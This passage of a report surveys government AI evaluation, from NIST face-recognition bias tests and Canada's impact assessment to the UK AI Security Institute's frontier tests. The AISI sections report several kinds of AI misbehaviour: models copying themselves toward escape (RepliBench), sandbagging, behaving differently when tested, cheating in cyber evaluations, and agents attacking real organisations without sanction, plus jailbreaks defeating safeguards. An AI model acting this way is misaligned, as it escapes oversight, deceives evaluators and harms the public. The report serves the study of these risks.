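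Governments could agree on measurement because they can accept a test result without agreeing on what it means. Suppose a model answers 62 of 100 biology questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of the subject, the uncertainty is about ten percentage points either way. With 1,000 questions, it would be about three. One government may see the score as a warning about biological weapons, and another as good news for its drug companies. Both can still agree on how many questions to ask, how to score the answers and how to report the uncertainty.

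In February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed that evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before running it
- explain their methods so that others can repeat the work
- match the test conditions to its purpose
- check the quality of the results
- report each evaluation separately
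- write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them
- include estimates of uncertainty and make tests realistic
- consider different languages and cultures

The third point matters because the way a model is tested affects how safe it looks. An evaluator trying to find the most a model can do should give it good tools, careful instructions and many attempts, but these are wrong for a test of what ordinary users will experience. In an invented example, the same model might solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks under ordinary conditions and 55% with better tools. Either figure could be right, but a country that reported the first would make the model look much safer than a country that reported the second.

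The members didn't name a danger that governments should test for in any of their eight points. They left that argument unsettled, listing whether evaluations should use "risk models" among their five open questions. A risk model is a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. For a biology test, the theory might be that amateurs fail at one particular laboratory step and an AI model could give them the advice they lack. The evaluator would then test the AI model on that step. Without such a theory, the evaluator can measure general knowledge of biology but can't say much about how dangerous the AI model is.

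Some attendees pointed out that evaluations don't always measure risk. That is true of public benchmarks, but an institute founded to minimise harm would once have treated risk as the reason for testing. The new name leaves open whether the purpose of testing is to measure risk, which made agreement easier but is also the name's main drawback.

### The network in 2026

The network has kept working under its new name, abbreviated NAAIMES. In July 2026 its members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers the automated evaluation of language models and is meant for outside evaluators. It explains how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, get the best performance from a model and find faults in a test.

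Three members also published papers on the questions left open in February, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of the models inside them, and about choosing which risks to examine. France's recommended first asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon, attack a computer or get around a model's safeguards. Risk therefore returned to the discussion, though in papers by individual members. The network's next guidance will focus on AI agents.

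Members with closer ties share more than testing methods. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership on AI safety science and renamed it a partnership on AI security. They will consider coordinating evaluations and exchanging staff, and will send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Six of the network's ten members are outside that alliance: the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. These six helped write the common testing rules but have no automatic right to see their partners' findings.

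## What governments evaluated before 2023

Governments evaluated AI systems for years before any of them founded an AI safety institute. They mostly wanted to know how a system treated the people it made decisions about. One of the most thorough studies came from NIST, the American standards agency.

### NIST's face-recognition study

Face-recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, calculates how similar two lists are, and declares a match if the score reaches a set threshold. If the photographs show different people, that is a false match. The false match rate at a threshold T is

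FMR(T) = different-person comparisons scoring T or more ÷ all different-person comparisons

The opposite error is a false non-match, when the software fails to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were police mugshots and pictures from immigration benefit applications, visa applications and border crossings. By 2019 critics often cited two studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as evidence that face recognition was biased, but those studies had tested software that guesses a person's sex, which is a different task.

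To compare countries, NIST first set each algorithm's threshold so that mugshots of different people produced about three false matches in 100,000 comparisons. It then used the same threshold for 195 billion comparisons between photographs of different people born in 24 countries. Most real systems also use one threshold for everybody. Many academic studies had instead adjusted the threshold to give every group the same false match rate, which hid the differences NIST was looking for.

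False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than 100. In the good-quality application photographs, rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. When one algorithm compared people of the same sex and country, its false match rate was 0.000046 for Poles and 0.0024 for Vietnamese people, about 50 times as high. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

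False non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three, and they depended more on the quality of the photograph.

The differences weren't inevitable. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates for East Asian faces, probably because of the photographs they were trained on, though NIST did not investigate causes. NIST detected no difference in false matches for a few developers' search algorithms.

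### What a hundredfold difference means

Suppose that, at a fixed threshold, the software wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of different people in group A and one in 1,000 in group B, a rate 100 times as high. In a million such comparisons within each group, it would make 10 false matches in group A and 1,000 in group B.

An average false match rate can hide this difference between groups. If 95% of a million comparisons involve group A and 5% involve group B, there will be about 60 false matches, or only six in 100,000, but 50 of the 60 will involve group B.

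The gap matters more when police search a database. If they compare an innocent person's photograph with 1,000 others from the same group, and each comparison is independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 1% in group A and 63% in group B. Some search algorithms don't work as a series of separate comparisons, so NIST tests searches as well as comparisons between two photographs.

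NIST published more than 1,200 pages of charts, mostly one per algorithm, so a police force could look up a developer by name. Developers had agreed to publication when they entered the tests. But NIST could not fail an algorithm, and Grother and colleagues noted that nobody had formally specified how large a difference was tolerable in any use of biometrics. NIST had been giving developers figures on group differences since 2017, but the developers' main incentive in its tests was still to reduce false non-matches overall.

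The study also did not examine what people do with a match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US after mistaken matches by March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed the suspect was not pregnant. A better algorithm might have avoided the bad match, but officers could also have caught the mistake by watching the video.

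### CDEI's review of bias

Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) studied organisations rather than software. Its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), which the chancellor announced in the October 2018 Budget, covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government.

CDEI issued an open call for evidence, interviewed finance and recruitment companies, and polled the public. It also commissioned the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, to research policing, and the AI company Faculty to research ways to reduce bias. The review's list of evidence includes no tests of products that employers or police forces were using, so it could describe risks but couldn't give error rates like NIST's.

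The sectors were at different stages of adopting algorithms. Recruiters were adopting them rapidly, and lenders had used data for decades. CDEI found very few tools in operation in British policing, and most of those in local government were new. Algorithms could clearly repeat old biases or introduce new ones, but it was much less clear whether they were more biased than the people who had made the decisions before.

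Many organisations could not have answered that question about themselves, because they didn't hold data on characteristics such as race. Some wrongly believed that data protection law stopped them from collecting it.

CDEI made 17 recommendations and did not ask for a new regulator or law. Its strongest proposal was a mandatory duty on all public bodies to publish information about algorithms that significantly influence important decisions about individuals. One of the review's three independent advisers wrote in the Institute for the Future of Work's *Reviewing bias is welcome, but stopping the amplification of historic inequalities* (2020) that the review "does not go far enough". The adviser blamed terms of reference built around the word "bias", which people mainly associate with individual prejudice.

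Ministers were slow to act on the transparency proposal. In November 2021 the UK government cited it when launching the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, but launched the standard only as a pilot. Critics then complained in the Law Gazette that ministers had dropped a plan for compulsory reporting. The government announced a reporting requirement in February 2024, the month CDEI was renamed. It defined the requirement's scope that December in the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024).

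The requirement led public bodies to publish many more records. They had published 59 by May 2025, 53 of them in the previous 12 months, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). By spring 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. This part of the government's ethics work therefore grew fastest after the government had turned its attention to frontier AI, which is evidence that frontier AI work did not simply replace ethics work.

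The requirement is still narrower than CDEI's proposal, because it covers central government rather than the whole public sector. It is also a policy, not a statute. In September 2024, Tim Clement-Jones, a member of the House of Lords, introduced a bill to regulate public bodies' algorithms. The government expressed "reservations" and argued that existing measures were enough, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords debate government approach to automated decision-making*.

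### Canada's impact assessment

Canadian officials must assess most automated systems that make or support the government's decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire, and officials complete it in five steps:

1. At the start of the design phase, they answer 65 questions about risk, such as what the system will decide, what data it uses and whether its effects are reversible. The answers can add up to 169 points.
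2. They answer 41 questions about consultation and safeguards, worth up to 77 points.
3. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, they deduct 15% from the risk score.
4. They convert the result into a percentage and an impact level. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75% and Level IV to 100%.
5. They meet the requirements for that level, repeat the assessment before the system goes into use, and publish the final result.

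A hypothetical system for checking benefit claims would fall in Level III if it scored 90 points for risk, or 53%. If its safeguards scored 62 out of 77, the deduction would lower its risk score to 76.5, or 45%, and move it to Level II. With 61 points for safeguards, it would miss the 80% mark and stay in Level III. Higher levels require stricter peer review and more human involvement in decisions.

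Officials who don't know the answer to a question are instructed to choose the option with the lowest score. A department can therefore get lighter requirements by knowing less about its own system. For example, a system with 88 points is in Level III, but if its designers don't know the answers behind four of those points, it scores 84 and falls into Level II.

For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a risk score of 30 for software that helps manage the employment insurance workload. That score put the software in Level I, so the department did not need a peer review or a public notice. Systems at higher levels get some independent scrutiny. A 2025 guide from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat allows reviewers to come from government, universities, civil society or private vendors.

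Early compliance was poor. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a Globe and Mail report that only one assessment had come in, from the Treasury Board itself. It also reported criticism that a questionnaire is a weak evaluation tool and that the score is open to interpretation. The board has since expanded the form, an earlier version of which had 51 questions on risk and 34 on safeguards. The added questions may give a fuller picture, but respondents can answer too generously as easily as before.

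### The EU's list and Singapore's AI Verify

The European expert group published its self-assessment list in July 2020, after a pilot with more than 350 participants, according to the European Commission's *AI HLEG*. To use the list, an organisation first brings together people who know different parts of the system. *European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group released their final Assessment List* mentions developers, data scientists, lawyers, managers and procurement staff, among others. This team chooses the questions relevant to its product, answers them under the seven requirements in the expert group's guidelines, and then decides what to change.

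That last step depended entirely on the organisation. Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2020) noted that the list was voluntary, had no certification scheme, and let users add or ignore questions. A careful company could learn a lot from it, but customers would have no way to tell if a careless one had skipped the fairness questions.

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in May 2022 to make companies' answers easier to check. It began as an early version for companies to try, and the government released the software as open source in June 2023. The government consulted Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines and other companies on the design.

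The AI Verify Foundation's current *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 11 principles and 106 checks. For each principle, the framework sets an outcome, a process for reaching it and the evidence a company should have. Under transparency, for example, the outcome is that users get the information they need about a system. The process is to write a policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. An outside auditor can ask to see the document, but it doesn't prove that staff follow the policy.

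The second part of AI Verify is a set of software tests. A company loads its model and a dataset, and the toolkit measures fairness, explainability and robustness without examining how the model works inside. The company can then combine these results with its answers to the checks in one report.

### A shared design

NIST, the Treasury Board, the EU's experts and Singapore's officials each started with a specific type of system used for a specific task, and mostly looked for harm to people they could identify. CDEI took the same approach to whole sectors. They differed in who supplied the evidence and whether the public could see it.

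| Evaluation | Who supplies the evidence | Published results | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's face-recognition tests | NIST | Yes, for named algorithms | Still running under a new name |
| CDEI's bias review | Companies, researchers, the public and officials | Yes, as one report | Finished; central government must publish transparency records |
| Canada's impact assessment | The department using the system, with peer review above Level I | Yes, compulsory | In use, with guidance updated in May |
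| EU self-assessment list | The organisation itself | Not required | Voluntary; web version still online in June |
| AI Verify | The company or an outside assessor | Company's choice | In use; extended to generative AI in 2025 |

NIST has kept testing face recognition algorithms through every change at the institute it hosts. A table in its *FRTE Demographics* now gives the ratio between each algorithm's worst and best false match rates across 50 groups, defined by region of birth, age and sex. NIST last updated that table in March 2025, but it still tests new algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia that SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026) covered in August.

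None of the five evaluations could by itself stop an organisation from using a biased system, but a court could do more. CDEI's review describes a Court of Appeal judgment against South Wales Police over its trial of live facial recognition. The judges found that the force had not taken reasonable steps to check its software for bias by race or sex, although there was no evidence that the software was biased. The force lost because equality law already required public bodies to check. A checklist could have helped the force meet that duty, but a company without such a duty was free not to use it.

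### Abilities nobody had tried

The older methods worked only if someone could say in advance what a system was for. CDEI chose risks that were "significant and imminent", in uses that already existed or were likely soon. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), early versions of AI Verify could test only models trained on labelled examples, such as ones that sort loan applications, so they could not test chatbots.

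Suppose two Canadian departments had used the same language model in 2022, one to sort letters and the other to help decide asylum claims. The second would have received a much higher impact score, reasonably, since a mistake there could ruin someone's life. But if the model could also write working malware, neither assessment would have revealed this unless someone had thought to test for it. Officials could describe only the capabilities they knew about, and under the Treasury Board's rule an unknown answer would have lowered the score.

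NIST's method would not have solved this problem either. Its staff could count false matches because they knew which photographs showed the same person. An evaluator testing for an ability nobody has used must first guess what the model might be able to do, then invent a task and decide what counts as success. NIST had little need to do this in 2019, since a face-recognition algorithm can't do much besides compare faces. A general-purpose language model can do many things its developer never planned, and a department's description of how it uses the model covers only a few of them.

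## What governments evaluate now

The newer testing institutes start with an ability that could do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network, rather than with a system's job. They then measure how much of that ability a model has. By December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier systems this way, and it published an overview that month in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

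### Hacking tasks and simulated networks

AISI's simplest hacking tests are separate tasks that each need one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Experts grade the tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them. In late 2023 the best models solved fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with one to three years' experience. Two years later the best models solved half. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could solve some expert-level tasks, which usually need more than ten years' experience.

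A real attack is a long chain of such steps, and a model may be able to do each one but lose track of the overall attack. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody defends the simulated network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so a model that finishes the range might still fail against a well-defended network.

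In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used both kinds of test to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, then ran it on the simulated company's network. On the separate tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

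The gap matters because a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model or repair its safeguards once people have copied it. Companies and hospitals have roughly the length of the gap to fix the weaknesses that the best closed models can find before attackers may have a similar tool without the safeguards. That tool may also be cheap. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and about $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. But V4 Pro was worse at hacking, and extra attempts help only if it sometimes gets past the step where it usually fails.

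AISI is less confident in its network result than in its result on the separate tasks, because it has only a few ranges and can't tell whether a model stops because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't keep to a long plan. The comparison is also no basis for predicting whether open models will match the jump that AISI recorded in April 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its ranges.

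Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. AISI's staff once spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around a leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

### Biology and chemistry

For biology and chemistry, AISI wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In 2022 models scored lower than the experts in biology, but by 2025 the best model scored roughly 61%.

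AISI also ran an uplift trial, because a model that can answer questions can't necessarily help an amateur do the work. People without a scientific background wrote laboratory plans for a virology task, some using a frontier model and others using only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high in the model group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

That figure compares odds, which are easy to mistake for success rates. Suppose 20 of every 100 people succeed with the internet alone. Their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Odds 4.7 times as high would be 1.175, or about 54 successes in 100. The success rate would then be 2.7 times as high, an uplift of 34 percentage points. AISI's report gives the odds ratio but not the two groups' success rates, so readers can't calculate the actual uplift.

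Producing a virus also takes much more than a feasible plan. AISI does report that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weaker, because determined people may both use the model more and work more carefully.

Question sets become less useful for evaluation as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that many benchmark tasks no longer give evaluators much information. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks.

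DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISSI, has 600 questions that could be asked for good or harmful purposes. The government chose the subject, and Scale ran the benchmark on about 30 frontier models, FedScoop reported. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

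Scale wanted DualChem to show how much a model helps a novice. Questions put only to models can't measure that directly, because they provide no comparison with people attempting the task without a model.

### Autonomy and loss of control

Testers measure the abilities a model would need to escape its operators, so that they have warning before one does. AISI's RepliBench tests the steps a model would need to copy itself: obtain its own files, get computing power, install the files on another machine and stay there. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks. By summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They did best at early steps, such as buying computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. The tasks are simplified, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

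A model could also hide its abilities by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that some models can do this when a tester tells them to. It then ran an automated check on more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model that, unprompted, reasoned openly about underperforming. In a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and behaved differently. The check could have missed a model that sandbagged without writing down its reasoning.

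In 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had little evidence of behaviour such as sandbagging outside controlled settings. It then disclosed on its blog a more serious case from 2026, in which AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during one of its routine cyber tests. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. AISI also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

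The incident is more worrying than a high RepliBench score, because nobody had asked the agents to act against real people. But one incident can't show how often a model would do this. AISI has studied the frequency in simulations, and in September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The incident also showed that a government's safety test can put the public at risk. In October AISI described changes it had made to secure its testing environment and said more work remained.

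### Safeguards

AI companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to block dangerous answers. AISI tests these safeguards by measuring how much work it takes to defeat them. By December 2025 its experts had defeated the safeguards of every system they had tested. They needed ten minutes to get one model to answer a range of forbidden biology questions, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

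Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to bypass won't stop a determined group, but AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Companies' safeguards were much stronger for biology than for most other subjects. Open-weight models had the weakest protection because anyone with the files can remove it.

More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. When AISI compared models from a public hacking competition, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The effort a company put into its defences mattered more. A government therefore can't assume that safeguards will improve as models become more capable.

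### Persuasion and emotional dependence

AISI's largest published experiments are about persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared these participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

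Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to use facts and evidence. With that instruction, they moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The researchers also made a small open model more persuasive by training a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, as much as one version of GPT-4o achieved. Someone running a covert campaign could do this without asking a large AI company for access.

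*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, which the 2025 study didn't do, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
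| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, against an AI limited to human speed and length | 0.0 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply, rather than from a better understanding of people. Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made it write short replies slowly, its lead disappeared.

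In the final experiment, AI was about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. But all the conversations were in writing, and canvassers may do better in person.

AISI also studies how people use AI for emotional support and whether they come to depend on it. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. During an outage at the chatbot service Character.AI, posts on a forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly rate, and many people described anxiety or restlessness. People who post there are probably more attached to their chatbots than most users, so these posts can't show how common dependence is.

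Some results were reassuring. In an experiment on political knowledge, people who used AI ended up about as well informed as people who searched the web.

### American tests of Chinese models

AISI's trends report doesn't name the models tested. The American unit, then called CAISI, named and ranked the models it tested in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

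When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The American models resisted this well-known technique, but they might not resist an expert, since AISI had defeated every system it tested.

CAISI also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's claims. The State and Commerce Departments had already been testing Chinese models with a standard list of questions in Chinese and English, according to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that CAISI's test had 190 open-ended questions. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government claims in 5% of its English answers and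 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

Two months later the unit expanded the question set to evaluate Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI. It reported a "CCP alignment score", the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model agrees with when asked about the subject. If a question has four talking points and the answer agrees with one, the answer scores 25%. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives the model about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English.

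This test looks a lot like older bias testing, because it compares the answers one model gives to people who write in different languages. But it checks for only one government's claims, so an American model that repeated the US government's claims would still score well.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the DeepSeek report made clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI was supposed to advance American AI as well as test it, which is a reason to look closely at its methods. In 2026 it described them in more detail. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions:

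P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates both from the results, then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 has about a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

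CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months, and AISI's hacking tasks implied five. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and some were private, so DeepSeek couldn't have trained on those. AISI's figure could also be right, because the gap can vary by subject. AISI tested only hacking, while CAISI combined five subjects, including mathematics and software engineering.

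The V4 Pro evaluation has no score for state narratives. CAISI published it in May 2026, so the reported June order to stop publishing can't explain the omission.

### One chatbot, two evaluations

The older and newer methods can give very different results for the same model. An evaluator using the older methods might test the city council's housing benefit chatbot with 500 questions, each written first in standard English and then with the mistakes of someone still learning the language. If the chatbot answers 460 of the first set correctly and 410 of the second, its error rate rises from 8% to 18%, so people with weaker English get more than twice as many wrong answers. The council could then rewrite the chatbot's instructions, send difficult questions to staff or switch it off.

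A frontier tester takes the model behind the chatbot, gives it hacking tools and runs it ten times on a simulated network. On average, the model completes 11 of the 32 steps in the attack. The developer could use this result to strengthen the model's safeguards, and a security agency could warn companies about the weaknesses the model exploited, but the council can't act on it.

| | Older evaluation | Newer evaluation |
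|---|---|---|
| Object tested | The council's chatbot, with its instructions and documents | The underlying model, with hacking tools |
| Harm counted | Wrong advice to people with weaker English | Progress towards an attack that hasn't happened |
| Access needed | The chatbot and realistic questions | The developer's cooperation before release, or the model's files if it is open-weight |
| Metric | Difference between two error rates | Average number of steps completed |
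| Who sees the result | The council, and residents if it publishes | Usually the developer and government first; the public may see a summary |

Neither result predicts the other. A developer could make the model refuse every hacking request without improving its advice on housing benefit, and the council could fix that advice while the model it rents still helps criminals.

NIST now evaluates newer models with a method close to the older one. In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which its Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs. Outside organisations supply a task and private data, developers submit models, and NIST scores them. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three uses: controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), reviewing variants in the human genome, and recognising events in public-safety images.

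Developers take part voluntarily, but the results will be public. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises a leaderboard with each model's name, score and margin of uncertainty, much as it has long done for face recognition. AITE started with results from one model, and NIST hopes to cover hundreds of tasks eventually. AITE still uses named tasks and public results, as the older method did, but NIST doesn't describe any of the first three tasks as a test for bias.

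### What happened to the ethics work

AISI's blog published 97 posts between February 2024 and October 2026, which give a rough idea of what the institute has focused on. The table counts each post once, by the main subject of its title and one-line summary. A post about a particular risk goes under that risk, even if it also introduces a method or a grant. Posts about several risks go in the last row, along with partnerships and general news. For posts without a date, the year comes from their place in the list.

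| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biology, chemistry, crime and safeguards | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| Loss of control and autonomy | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Effects on people and society | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Testing methods and tools | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Several subjects, partnerships and general news | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 23 | 33 | 41 |

The 2024 column understates the early work on weapons and hacking because the first evaluations covered several risks at once and are counted in the last row. Each post counts the same, whether it reports a study with 77,000 participants or makes a short announcement. Another reader might classify a few posts differently, but that probably wouldn't change the overall pattern.

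Work on people and society stayed at about a tenth of the posts each year, even after ministers put "security" in AISI's name. In 2026 it included one study of whether AI systems admit to being AI and another of why they flatter users. AISI also published a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI raises productivity, a topic that belongs to the adoption framing.

But none of the 97 titles or summaries mentions bias or fairness, though AISI did some early work on bias. Similarly, the EU's Code of Practice treats manipulation as a compulsory risk but discrimination as an optional one.

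Persuasion and emotional dependence raise ethical questions about whether people can make up their own minds. Testing for them doesn't replace testing for bias, meaning whether a system treats some people worse than others. In the 2026 persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants by politics, personal background and psychology into 49 overlapping groups, and AI had a clear lead over human persuaders in 45 of them. Fairness research also compares groups, but Hackenburg and colleagues did so to check that AI's advantage was general, not to find out who was most at risk.

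These institutes still work on the ethical questions that become more urgent as models grow more capable. They have mostly left unequal treatment to regulators, standards agencies and the organisations that use AI.

### The model and the world around it

In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that evaluations of a model can't by themselves establish whether it is safe in real use. Each company that uses a model adds its own instructions, data and staff, and harm may come from any of them. The institute wanted governments to combine evaluations with other tools, such as monitoring products after release.

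The testing institutes have conceded much of this. The British government announced AISI's trends report in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), which said the report covered "controlled tests, not real-world use". AISI warned that its results might not carry over to real settings, where cost and delays also matter. NIST has noted that evaluators often claim more than a benchmark measures, for example when they treat correct answers to mathematics problems as proof of mathematical reasoning.

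AISI has also broadened its research beyond the models themselves. Its uplift and persuasion trials test people as they use a model. It gave 20 grants for research on making society more resilient to AI, and in 2026 it analysed 177,000 tools that AI agents use, to learn what people ask agents to do. These studies address part of the criticism, but they don't show whether a particular council's chatbot gives bad advice.

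CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that even evaluators of weapons and hacking risks should first identify the harm, who might cause it and what now stops them, then measure how far the model removes that obstacle. AISI's uplift trial, unlike a set of exam questions, comes close to this approach.

Governments still have good reason to test the model itself. A fault in a widely used model can affect thousands of products at once, and the developer may be able to fix it before any of them are built. If governments waited to test each product, they would miss those that criminals build and don't submit for testing, and they would find some dangers only after release.

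### What outsiders can check

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that, until the report's release, the institute had shared its results mainly with government and AI companies. The report gives trends without naming models or companies, and it withholds the methods for high-risk tests. In 2026 AISI became more open about its hacking evaluations, publishing separate posts on named models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The American unit was reportedly becoming less open, and the US government's new cyber benchmarks are classified.

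Publishing a set of questions about weapons could help someone build a weapon, but AISI could publish the two groups' success rates in its uplift trial without revealing any biology.

Fuller publication lets readers check AISI's claims, as its persuasion research shows. AISI's trends report says that persuasiveness increases with model size for both open and closed models. In the paper behind that statement, Hackenburg and colleagues found a clear increase among the open models they had trained in the same way, about 1.8 points for every tenfold rise in training compute. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, the estimated increase was only 0.3 points, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 1.2 to a rise of 1.9, and GPT-4o was more persuasive than the larger GPT-4.5. Readers can find this mismatch by comparing the two documents, but they can't do the same for most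 of AISI's work on weapons because there is no second document to read.

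## Explanations of the shift

Three governments turned towards catastrophic risk within about eight months in 2023. Britain's taskforce shifted its focus from AI adoption to testing frontier models between April and September, the US founded its AI Safety Institute in November, and the EU agreed its rules for the most powerful models in December.

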